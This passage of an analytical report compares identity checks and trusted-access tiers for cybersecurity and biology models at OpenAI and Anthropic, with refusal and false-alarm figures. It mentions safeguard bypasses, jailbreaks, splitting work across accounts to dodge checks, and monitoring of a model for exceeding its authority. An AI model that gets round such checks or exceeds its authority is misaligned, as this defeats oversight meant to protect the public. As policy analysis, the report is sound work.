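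A contributor to *Why do some models require verification?* suspected that OpenAI also wants its bans to last for life. Without an identity check, a banned user can open a new account with another email address and payment card. If OpenAI keeps a record of whom it has verified, the same person can't verify again without somebody else's document. This motive is speculation, but the current limit of one account per person would have this effect, and would be equally useful against fraudsters and companies copying models.

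### Anthropic's check and the role of Persona

Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic emailed many of its users on June 10, 2026 to announce a new privacy policy that would introduce identity checks from July 8. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a user might see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. As with OpenAI, this list doesn't specify an amount of computation or spending that would trigger a check.

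Anthropic asks for almost the same evidence. An individual needs a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. Somebody acting for an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The business check includes that person's own document, so Anthropic gets the name of at least one responsible individual at each company it verifies this way.

Anthropic also uses Persona. According to Anthropic, Persona collects and stores the images of the document and the selfie, while Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses the data and how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform when they need to, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems. It uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it.

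The companies differ most in how they handle failed checks. Anthropic allows several attempts and invites people who still can't verify to contact it for a staff review. OpenAI offers a retry or an appeal only in some of its verification processes. Human review helps honest applicants with damaged documents, but it also gives a persistent impostor a chance to persuade the reviewer. Both developers use Persona, so a technique that fools its document or face check could work against both.

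### Keeping a verified account in the right hands

Once OpenAI has approved the engineer, it attaches the approval to an account and treats whoever signs in as the verified person. A criminal who couldn't pass the check can therefore try to steal an approved account. Litan told IT Brew that verifying accounts isn't enough, because criminals can take over a machine that is signing in and hijack its credentials.

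Attackers can get past ordinary sign-in checks in several ways. OpenAI's *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?* describes emailing a code when somebody signs in from a new device or an unusual place. An attacker who controls the victim's email can read the code, and an attacker with a convincing fake sign-in page can trick the victim into entering it there.

Passkeys remove the need for a code. When a user registers a passkey, their device creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the website the public key. At each sign-in, the website sends a new random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The device ties the passkey to the genuine website's address, so a fake page can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. Many passkeys can be copied between a user's phone and computer through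 an online account, which is convenient but gives an attacker another account to target. A hardware security key is a small physical device that keeps the private key inside it.

Individual Daybreak users must have at least one such device. OpenAI requires a device model that is currently certified by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, and that doesn't allow its private key to be exported. During registration, the device sends signed information about its model, so OpenAI can confirm that the user isn't substituting a passkey stored on a phone.

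The user must also turn on a setting that OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes. The account then needs at least two secure sign-in methods. OpenAI shortens sessions and switches off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. A user who loses every sign-in method can get back in only with a recovery key they saved earlier, and must then wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass these rules, so an attacker can't talk them into resetting the account. If the user turns the setting off or no longer has a qualifying device, they can lose their Daybreak approval and have to verify their identity again.

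OpenAI moved the deadline for these requirements twice. When it announced the setting, it said that individual members of its cybersecurity programme would need it from June 1, 2026. It later changed the date to September 1. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* also gives that date, and the security-key maker Yubico (2026) announced on September 1 that the requirement had taken effect. Between August 20 and September 7, however, OpenAI changed its help page to give existing users until October 1. The page still showed that date in mid-November, so it was the final deadline for those users. Both dates may be right if new applicants had to comply from September 1.

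Organizations could instead attest that their staff sign in through a company system that resists phishing. This suits large employers, which already manage their own accounts, but OpenAI has to rely on the organization's word. Some people fit neither route. The first applicant in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* had held access since April through a work address that wasn't eligible for the new setting. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal address, but the new account failed verification. The limit of one verified account per person may have been the cause, though the applicant received no explanation.

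A hardware key protects an account when an engineer signs in. It does much less against malware on a computer where the engineer has already signed in, although shorter sessions limit how long an intruder can use a stolen one. The key also can't stop the engineer from lending the account to somebody else.

Programs that use the API are also difficult to verify, because they normally identify themselves with an API key, a secret string of characters that works for anyone who has it. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialized cybersecurity models, OpenAI also requires requests to come from internet addresses it has approved, so a stolen key is not enough. Most API products don't have this protection.

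A verified company may also give thousands of its own customers access to the model, none of whom OpenAI has checked. OpenAI lets companies label each request with an identifier for the end user. Since June 2026, a dashboard has shown which identifiers are connected with blocked requests, so the company can find and remove a suspicious customer. But the company chooses the identifiers, so OpenAI knows who that customer is only if the company has checked and is willing to tell OpenAI.

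## What verification unlocks at the leading developers

Customers who pass these checks mainly gain permission to use a model for work its safeguards would otherwise block, and they get little or no extra computation. In early December 2026, OpenAI ran Daybreak for cybersecurity and two programmes for biology, while Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program.

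The table below gives their main terms. Its cybersecurity rows come from OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak and those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Mythos, Opus and Sonnet are Anthropic model families, and Mythos is the most capable.

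| Programme | Who may apply | Evidence asked | What it unlocks | What stays forbidden or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, organizations, governments | Identity check and a secured account, or details of the organization and its defensive work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models | Unauthorized testing; access for customers or other outsiders |
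| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Separate approval and stronger verification | GPT-5.6 Cyber; fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | As for Blue; GPT-6 Cyber without further approval |
| Cyber Verification, Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals, organizations | Identity or business check; description of security work | Malware analysis, incident response and checking suspected flaws | Penetration testing and exploit development |
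| Cyber Verification, Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Also proof of a testing record and staff background checks | Penetration testing and exploit development | The highest-severity techniques |
| Cyber Verification, Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Also authority to test critical systems | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Extortion, mass destruction of data and other acts banned in every tier |
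| Life Sciences Verification (Anthropic) | Life sciences professionals | Application and vetting | Mythos for professional biology research | Work that safeguards in other fields block |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organizations | Identity, affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution | General models for biology research | Uses outside the approved application |
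| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Business customers, US university labs | Verification of the organization; intended research | Specialized biology models | Products for customers; access for outsiders |

Customers can't simply buy these permissions. OpenAI says a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee Daybreak access, although individuals need a paid plan to apply. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme also requires a paid account, and Anthropic decides separately whether to approve each applicant.

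### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. That month it also released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous abilities. By April OpenAI was also giving some organizations a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the participants.

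In June OpenAI updated the next specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reported that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. The general model, GPT-5.5, scored only slightly lower, at 81.8%. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* recommended ordinary approved access for most defensive work. It reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs that need offensive techniques, such as developing exploits or red teaming, in which a team acts as the attacker.

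In August the company turned that division into two tiers, Blue and Red, described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue relaxes the systems that screen security requests but leaves the model's own trained refusals in place. Red adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. It counted how often each model did what the request asked:

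- GPT-5.6 Sol for an ordinary customer: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6 Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0%

OpenAI ran every model at the highest reasoning level it offers publicly, so the ordinary customer in this test already had the top setting, and it didn't get them past the refusals. GPT-5.6 Cyber tends to use more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is unlikely to explain a jump from 2% to 95% in a test of whether a model complies. OpenAI designed the test itself, and the results don't show how often a determined user could get an answer by disguising a request or splitting it up.

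Judging by these figures, Blue seems almost useless, but GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges once their account had passed an OpenAI check. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Kassianik and colleagues used practice puzzles, which the model itself may not have refused once the screening systems let them through, while OpenAI's test used requests that the model usually refuses. Blue may therefore help a great deal with moderately sensitive work but very little with the most sensitive work.

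Red doesn't always bring more ability. On ExploitBench, a test of turning a browser flaw into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue beat GPT-5.6 Cyber when OpenAI limited each run to 300 steps, though the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6 Cyber also did worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. A security team that mainly reviews code might do better with Blue.

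After approval, ordinary safeguards stay in place until an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user must also switch it on before a request. A company can therefore keep most of its work under ordinary safeguards. Even with Daybreak on, OpenAI may block a request, slow it down or send it to another model. *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI's application form for organizations, says that collecting identification and details of a customer's work won't prevent all misuse.

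### Why GPT-6 Astra needs Red

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company held back some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities. OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can do either of the following:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention
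- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also succeeded much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting 20 recent browser flaws, and used far fewer output tokens. A limit on computation would therefore have restricted Astra less than Sol.

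OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release as having much stronger protection against harmful cyber actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, and admitted that the safeguards would hinder legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted.

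OpenAI hasn't yet completed that extension. In November, it still limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers and said it was working on access for Blue. By the end of the month, it had added an exception for Blue users whose workspace or API organization has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra has no such exception, and a user needs Red approval for the request itself.

The exception suggests that OpenAI relies heavily on the organization behind the account. Individuals can get Blue after proving who they are and securing their accounts, while Red normally requires a business that has passed a separate review. If an employee misuses Astra, OpenAI can hold the company responsible as well as the employee.

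OpenAI also applies the Astra rule to GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Someone with Blue alone must choose between a newer model with ordinary safeguards and an older one that refuses less. Blue will become less useful with each release unless OpenAI extends it to the new models.

GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest terms. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and a check of the organization's security. Anyone using it through the API must work in a designated project. Organizations whose agreements prevent OpenAI from retaining their data must also set up a separate form of safety processing.

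### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic began by giving about 50 partners of its choosing access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This was part of Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months.

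In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organizations whose software could cause catastrophic harm if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Choosing this way put the model where it could protect the most people, but gave a small security firm little chance of joining, however trustworthy.

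When it announced the expansion, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such abilities to everyone. Later that month, Anthropic partly solved this problem by releasing one model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

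*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair, which Anthropic launched on November 9. The two are still the same model and have the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a verified customer pays nothing extra for the permission.

For most technical work, the versions perform almost equally well. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap was larger between the 5.1 versions on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

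Since version 5.1, Anthropic has let Fable users look for software flaws without verification, though the system still sends requests for penetration testing and exploit development to Opus models. Anthropic expected the change to cut interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Many developers who only want to check their own software may no longer need to apply for verification.

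Customers can also get the model's results without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic bills the scans as ordinary token use, so a company can spend heavily on Anthropic's most capable model without joining the verification programme.

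### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos. The tiers differ in what work they permit, how many people can use them, and how long Anthropic expects a decision to take.

| Tier | Maximum number of users | Target for a decision |
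|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | 25 | None |

For Defense Access, Anthropic verifies the person or business and asks what security work they do. Much of the process relies on organizations' own statements, including a required attestation that they use a second sign-in step and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require sign-in methods that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived API keys.

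Red Team Access requires evidence that others can check. A testing firm can qualify with one of several public credentials in its own name, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
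- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a recent contract, test report or client reference, with confidential details removed where necessary

A company's own red team must show that the company has a serious security programme, name the team and its leader, and confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance. It also needs certified staff, published work or a past test report. Anthropic prefers evidence from a public register or from the body that issued a certificate, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

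Unlike an identity document, these requirements give good evidence of professional purpose. Someone planning a single attack would struggle to show a year of trading and two certified colleagues. The CVE credit is easier to obtain, since a skilled criminal could find one flaw and report it. Anthropic can still refuse an applicant who meets a set of requirements but looks suspicious.

In the Claude Console, where customers manage API access, every administrator counts towards the user limit, even if they never use the model for security work. If an organization exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. For the two higher tiers, an organization can add only people from the team it named in its application.

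Specialized Access is for a small number of teams that have permission to attack critical systems, such as aircraft operating systems or the networks that move money between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain which of their tasks Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power station doesn't by itself qualify a company, because Defense Access covers most of the work of protecting one.

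Every tier bans physical damage, extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data or devices, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system to make it unavailable. Anthropic also bans any request that states a malicious purpose, but a criminal can easily avoid this rule by leaving the purpose out.

By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems and independent research, including work for bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. A firm using the model for clients needs another approval for each service. Its staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may receive only the finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products that give customers no direct control of the model. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own requests.

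### Biology programmes

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* described an earlier arrangement for selected institutions that already had contracts with the company.

OpenAI let its models give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use biology while still blocking help with weapons. It considered each institution's laboratory safety, security and intended use before granting access.

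Organizations can now apply online through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use the company's general models for work such as vaccine development or genetic analysis. The applicant must prove their identity, their connection to the organization and their authority to act for it. The proposed research must also fit what the institution normally does, so a genetics institute would have an easier case than a marketing company. The terms cover controls against misuse by insiders and the appointment of a named person to oversee access. The organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also pay certain third-party claims if somebody uses its access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so.

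For more advanced research, OpenAI offers a family of specialized models called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the models in April for business customers in the United States, and the company opened them to eligible organizations worldwide in September. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules to prevent misuse, and limit access to approved staff.

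The first version of GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of biology research skills. In a separate test on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does. Making ten attempts uses more inference compute than making one, and OpenAI didn't report how a single attempt performed, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the model and how much from the repeated attempts.

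OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, with an older model and stricter monitoring. Research includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires further review. A US university lab can apply through its lead scientist, but the plan for these labs doesn't include API access. Its approval doesn't cover the rest of the university.

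Anthropic took longer to give biologists access to its strongest models. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research because the system passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. In August, *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was developing with the US government.

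This became the Life Sciences Verification Program. Members use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, but its other restrictions still apply. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations, but had expanded the programme by November. Access can matter a great deal to a drug company because about half the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic considers typical.

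Both companies require separate approval for each field. A penetration tester with Red Team Access still faces Anthropic's biology safeguards, and a biologist whom OpenAI has approved for GPT-Rosalind would have to apply separately for Daybreak.

### Who restricts high compute itself

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a general rule requiring customers to identify themselves to use more inference compute. OpenAI sells pro mode and its highest reasoning settings to ordinary customers, and Anthropic offers effort levels up to max on the public Fable models.

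Anthropic sells the faster mode of Mythos 5.2 only through its trusted-access programmes. The mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. The identity check comes with Mythos and its looser safeguards rather than with the speed, since Anthropic offers the same mode on Fable 5.2 at the same price.

Fast mode also doesn't make the model think for longer. If an agent took ten hours to produce a million tokens, fast mode could reduce the time to four hours for the same number of tokens and raise the cost from $40 to $80. An attacker might value the speed, since defenders would have less time to respond.

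Anthropic doesn't give verified customers a larger compute allowance either. On its Max and Ultra subscriptions, customers can use up to half of their weekly limit on Mythos and Fable combined, and can pay for more after that. On the cheaper Pro plan, they can use Mythos only by buying credits. The same rules apply to Fable.

OpenAI does treat some long runs differently, but it does so by monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. OpenAI warns that this monitoring may interrupt legitimate long-running agent tasks. When it does, a ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review the action and continue, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more security requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Customers can face either restriction without having been asked to verify their identity.

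OpenAI's 2025 verification rule for o3 is the closest any of these developers has come to restricting high compute. The rule applied to the whole model, including short requests, and largely exempted the highest spenders.

Access to Google's and xAI's most compute-heavy modes also depended on price in 2025. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, on a plan that cost about $250 a month. xAI offered Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several agents on the same problem, for $300 a month. These terms are more than a year old and may have changed, so the conclusion is firmer for OpenAI and Anthropic.

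Today's programmes show that developers can verify customers and attach permissions to their accounts. But no large developer appears to have tested what happens when it asks for identification at a certain level of spending, so these programmes provide almost no direct evidence about how well an identity check on high compute would work.

### Two applicants in December 2026

Suppose an independent security researcher and an established penetration-testing firm each apply to both companies on December 7, 2026. The researcher looks for flaws in public software and earns bug bounties. The firm has CREST accreditation and 40 testers, and it attacks clients' networks under contract.

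At Anthropic, the researcher can apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid plan, an identity document and perhaps a selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer by Wednesday, December 9. If Anthropic approves them, they can use Mythos 5.2 to analyse malware and check whether a suspected flaw is real. They can't use it for penetration testing or to develop exploits, and they need another approval to use it for paying clients. If Anthropic turns them down, they can reapply after seven days.

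At OpenAI, the researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue. They must first secure their account with a hardware key and then verify their identity. OpenAI doesn't promise a date for its decision. Approval would reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the researcher would still face ordinary safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic would relax safeguards for this person on its most capable model, while OpenAI would relax them only on older ones.

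The researcher might want to write a full exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic normally gives individuals access for that work. OpenAI has made exceptions for some people but doesn't accept individual applications for Red. Registering a company might help at Anthropic if the company then earned a CVE credit in its own name, though Anthropic could still refuse access.

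The firm would apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. Its accreditation is sufficient evidence of its testing record, but it must also attest to measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, which would be by December 21, but current demand makes a later date likely. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits. All 40 testers would fit within the limit of 75 if the firm has no more than 35 additional administrators.

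Red Team Access alone wouldn't let the firm test its clients' networks. The firm would have to register that service separately, which takes about another week. It can register once Anthropic has approved it for any tier, so this review may overlap with the one for Red Team Access. If they don't overlap, the earliest likely date for client testing is December 28.

At OpenAI, the firm would apply for Daybreak Red, again with no promised decision date. Approval would give it GPT-5.6 Cyber and fewer refusals on both Astra models. The firm would need a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

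OpenAI's rules are less clear about client work. They allow testing on systems someone else owns if the tester has explicit permission, which would seem to include a contract with a client. But they also forbid customer-facing uses and direct companies with such uses to a partner programme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says covers managed services and customer engagements. A careful firm would ask OpenAI which rule applies before testing a client's systems.

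On December 7, both applicants can already pay for more computation by running Fable 5.2 in fast mode or using OpenAI's highest reasoning settings, with the same safeguards as other customers.

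## Checking by spending, by model or by request

No one has tested an identity check triggered by spending, so the case for one rests mostly on arithmetic. Developers have more experience with checks that apply to a whole model or to risky requests. Anthropic has reported how often its safeguards interrupt users.

### A spending threshold

A spending threshold would cost little to run, because the developer could use its billing records to track each account's monthly spending and ask for identification when it reached a set amount. Jailbreaks wouldn't get around the check, because rewording a request, which may fool a classifier, doesn't lower the account's spending.

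The check could also be limited to a small group. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers, and 20,000 accounts exceed the threshold, including 40 of the misusers' accounts. Then 1 in 500 of the customers the developer checks is a misuser, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all customers. The threshold makes each check 20 times more likely to reach a misuser and leaves 98% of accounts alone, but the developer never asks the other 60 misusers for a document.

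If the pass rates match those in the earlier example of a document check, half of the 40 misusers and 95% of the honest customers checked would pass. The developer would then stop 20 misusers and wrongly reject 998 honest customers, about 50 for each misuser stopped. Checking every account would stop 50 misusers, more than twice as many, but would wrongly reject about 50,000 honest people, or 1,000 for each misuser stopped.

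The honest customers affected by a spending threshold are likely to be some of the developer's best. Some serious misuse is also cheap enough to stay below it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for AISI's hardest test network was $168, so someone could run five attacks at that cost without reaching a threshold of $1,000 a month.

A misuser who does need a lot of compute can split the work among several accounts to keep each one below the threshold. Anthropic reports that companies copying its models often use thousands of fake accounts. Suppose 20 of the 40 heavy misusers in the example do this. Then only about 1 in 1,000 customers above the threshold is a misuser, and the developer misses 80 of the original 100 misusers.

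A limit of one verified account per person wouldn't prevent this, because nobody has to show a document for an account below the threshold. The developer could add up the totals of accounts that share a payment card or a device. This would catch careless people, but probably not a group that can run thousands of accounts.

### A check on the whole model

A developer can instead require identification from everyone who uses a particular model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. The rule is easy to explain and needs no running total of spending or classifier for requests. It also covers misuse that costs little, because a customer must pass the check before asking the first question.

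The drawback is that many people must identify themselves for work that poses no particular risk. In Anthropic's early data on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the safeguards that send risky requests to another model. This suggests that if Anthropic had required identification for the whole model, most of the people it checked would probably have wanted help with ordinary coding or office work.

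Restricting a whole model can also cut off permitted users if the developer doesn't know who its users are. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so on June 12 it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until July 1.

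A model-level check also doesn't restrict access to other models with similar abilities. The government's order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic investigated and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, so requiring identification for Fable 5 alone would have given little protection. The check is most useful when a model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't.

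*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes extending this approach to all AI systems, with three tiers:

- AI for Learning: deliberately limited systems that people may use anonymously
- AI for Exploration: stronger systems, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as ability rises
- Full-Scale Frontier AI: the most capable systems, for vetted organizations and purposes only, with a record of all use

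An independent body would set the boundaries between tiers. It would judge each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. It would then assign the system to the highest tier that any of these indicated, so a company couldn't avoid the frontier tier by describing a very capable system as educational.

The proposal would be a drastic change. Individuals can use Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra today, but both would probably belong in the frontier tier. An agent that can create subagents reaches the highest of the five autonomy levels, which pushes it towards the frontier tier even if its other abilities are modest. Ordinary coding agents now routinely create subagents.

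But the autonomy scale suggests a more precise rule. The proposal counts agents as AI systems, so the same model could be in a lower tier when it answers single questions and a higher one when it works unattended for days. That would come close to an identity check on high-compute modes. Nobody has tested the scheme, and its proponents don't claim it would eliminate misuse.

### A check on risky requests

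A request-level check leaves the model open to everyone and restricts only certain kinds of work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes such a check in Fable 5 and 5.1, where classifiers examine every request and anything else the model reads, such as files and search results. A harmless question can therefore trigger them if an attached document contains something suspicious.

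When a classifier flags a request, the system normally reruns it on a weaker model and tells the user. Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. API customers must set up this rerouting themselves, or the request stops. Users who want looser safeguards must apply for verification separately, so identity checks don't happen in the middle of a conversation.

A false alarm does less harm if the request is rerouted to a weaker model than if it is refused, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. A misuser gets that answer too, so the method depends on the weaker model being much less dangerous.

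Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware, and intends to allow benign work such as debugging. The two groups in between are high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, and low-risk dual-use work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk dual-use work is part of a security professional's normal job, and that legitimate work differs from misuse in who is doing it and with what authority. It expected to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it could limit access to people it knew were trustworthy.

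Anthropic also has its classifiers flag some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. With this margin, a user whose jailbreak gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only low-risk material. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier Anthropic model.

### How often the classifiers interrupt people

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards rerouted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate was far higher for some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which covers independent tests of the model, shows a 100% fallback rate on a benchmark called ProgramBench. On Frontier-Bench, a set of demanding software engineering tasks, the classifiers triggered 42% of the time, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*.

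Biologists were worse off because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. In August it retrained the classifier and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. This mostly helped people with medical or educational questions rather than professional researchers.

Anthropic set looser limits for Opus 5, which it released in July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model comes close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but is much worse at exploiting them. Any user can therefore ask it to look for flaws in source code. The classifiers still flag penetration testing, exploit development and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic associates more with malicious users. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program get a less restricted version.

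Anthropic expected its cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Mowshowitz reports that the intervention rate on Frontier-Bench fell from 42% to 5%, an 88% reduction, which fits that estimate. OpenAI's classifiers never intervened when its competing model, Sol, took the same test. A developer can therefore greatly reduce interruptions without asking anybody for identification, at least when the model is less dangerous.

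These figures aren't false-alarm rates, because they include requests that Anthropic meant to block. Judging by Anthropic's billing rules, false alarms are probably more common in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic charges for some biology requests that it blocks before the model answers, partly because its false-alarm rates in biology are among its lowest. It doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests.

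Stricter rules can also add false alarms for little benefit. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before. The technique had revealed only flaws that weaker models could also find.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly interrupt honest people. Suppose each of the 1,000,000 accounts in the earlier example runs one session, and the classifiers flag 5% of the sessions. At most 100 of those 50,000 flagged sessions belong to misusers. In many of the others, the classifiers may have correctly identified the subject as penetration testing or virology, but the subject doesn't show whether the person has a good reason for asking.

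### The argument for access controls

About a year before Anthropic released Fable 5, Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed using identity to solve this problem. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some requests are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize, and so might someone trying to help a virus escape the immune system.
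2. Users can lie about themselves in a conversation, so the developer needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity document, proof of affiliation or a biosafety certificate.
3. Experts can divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what evidence each requires. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to all, gene-editing protocols require identification, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.
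4. A classifier can identify the category of each answer and check whether the user has the right credentials. If not, the system refuses and explains how to qualify. In doubtful cases it might answer but keep a more detailed log.
5. Honest experts then get answers that the developer would otherwise refuse. Misusers find it harder to break a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, because the system refuses those parts too unless the user has credentials.

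The premise that text alone is not enough holds up well. Anthropic gives nearly the same explanation for blocking penetration testing on Fable 5.

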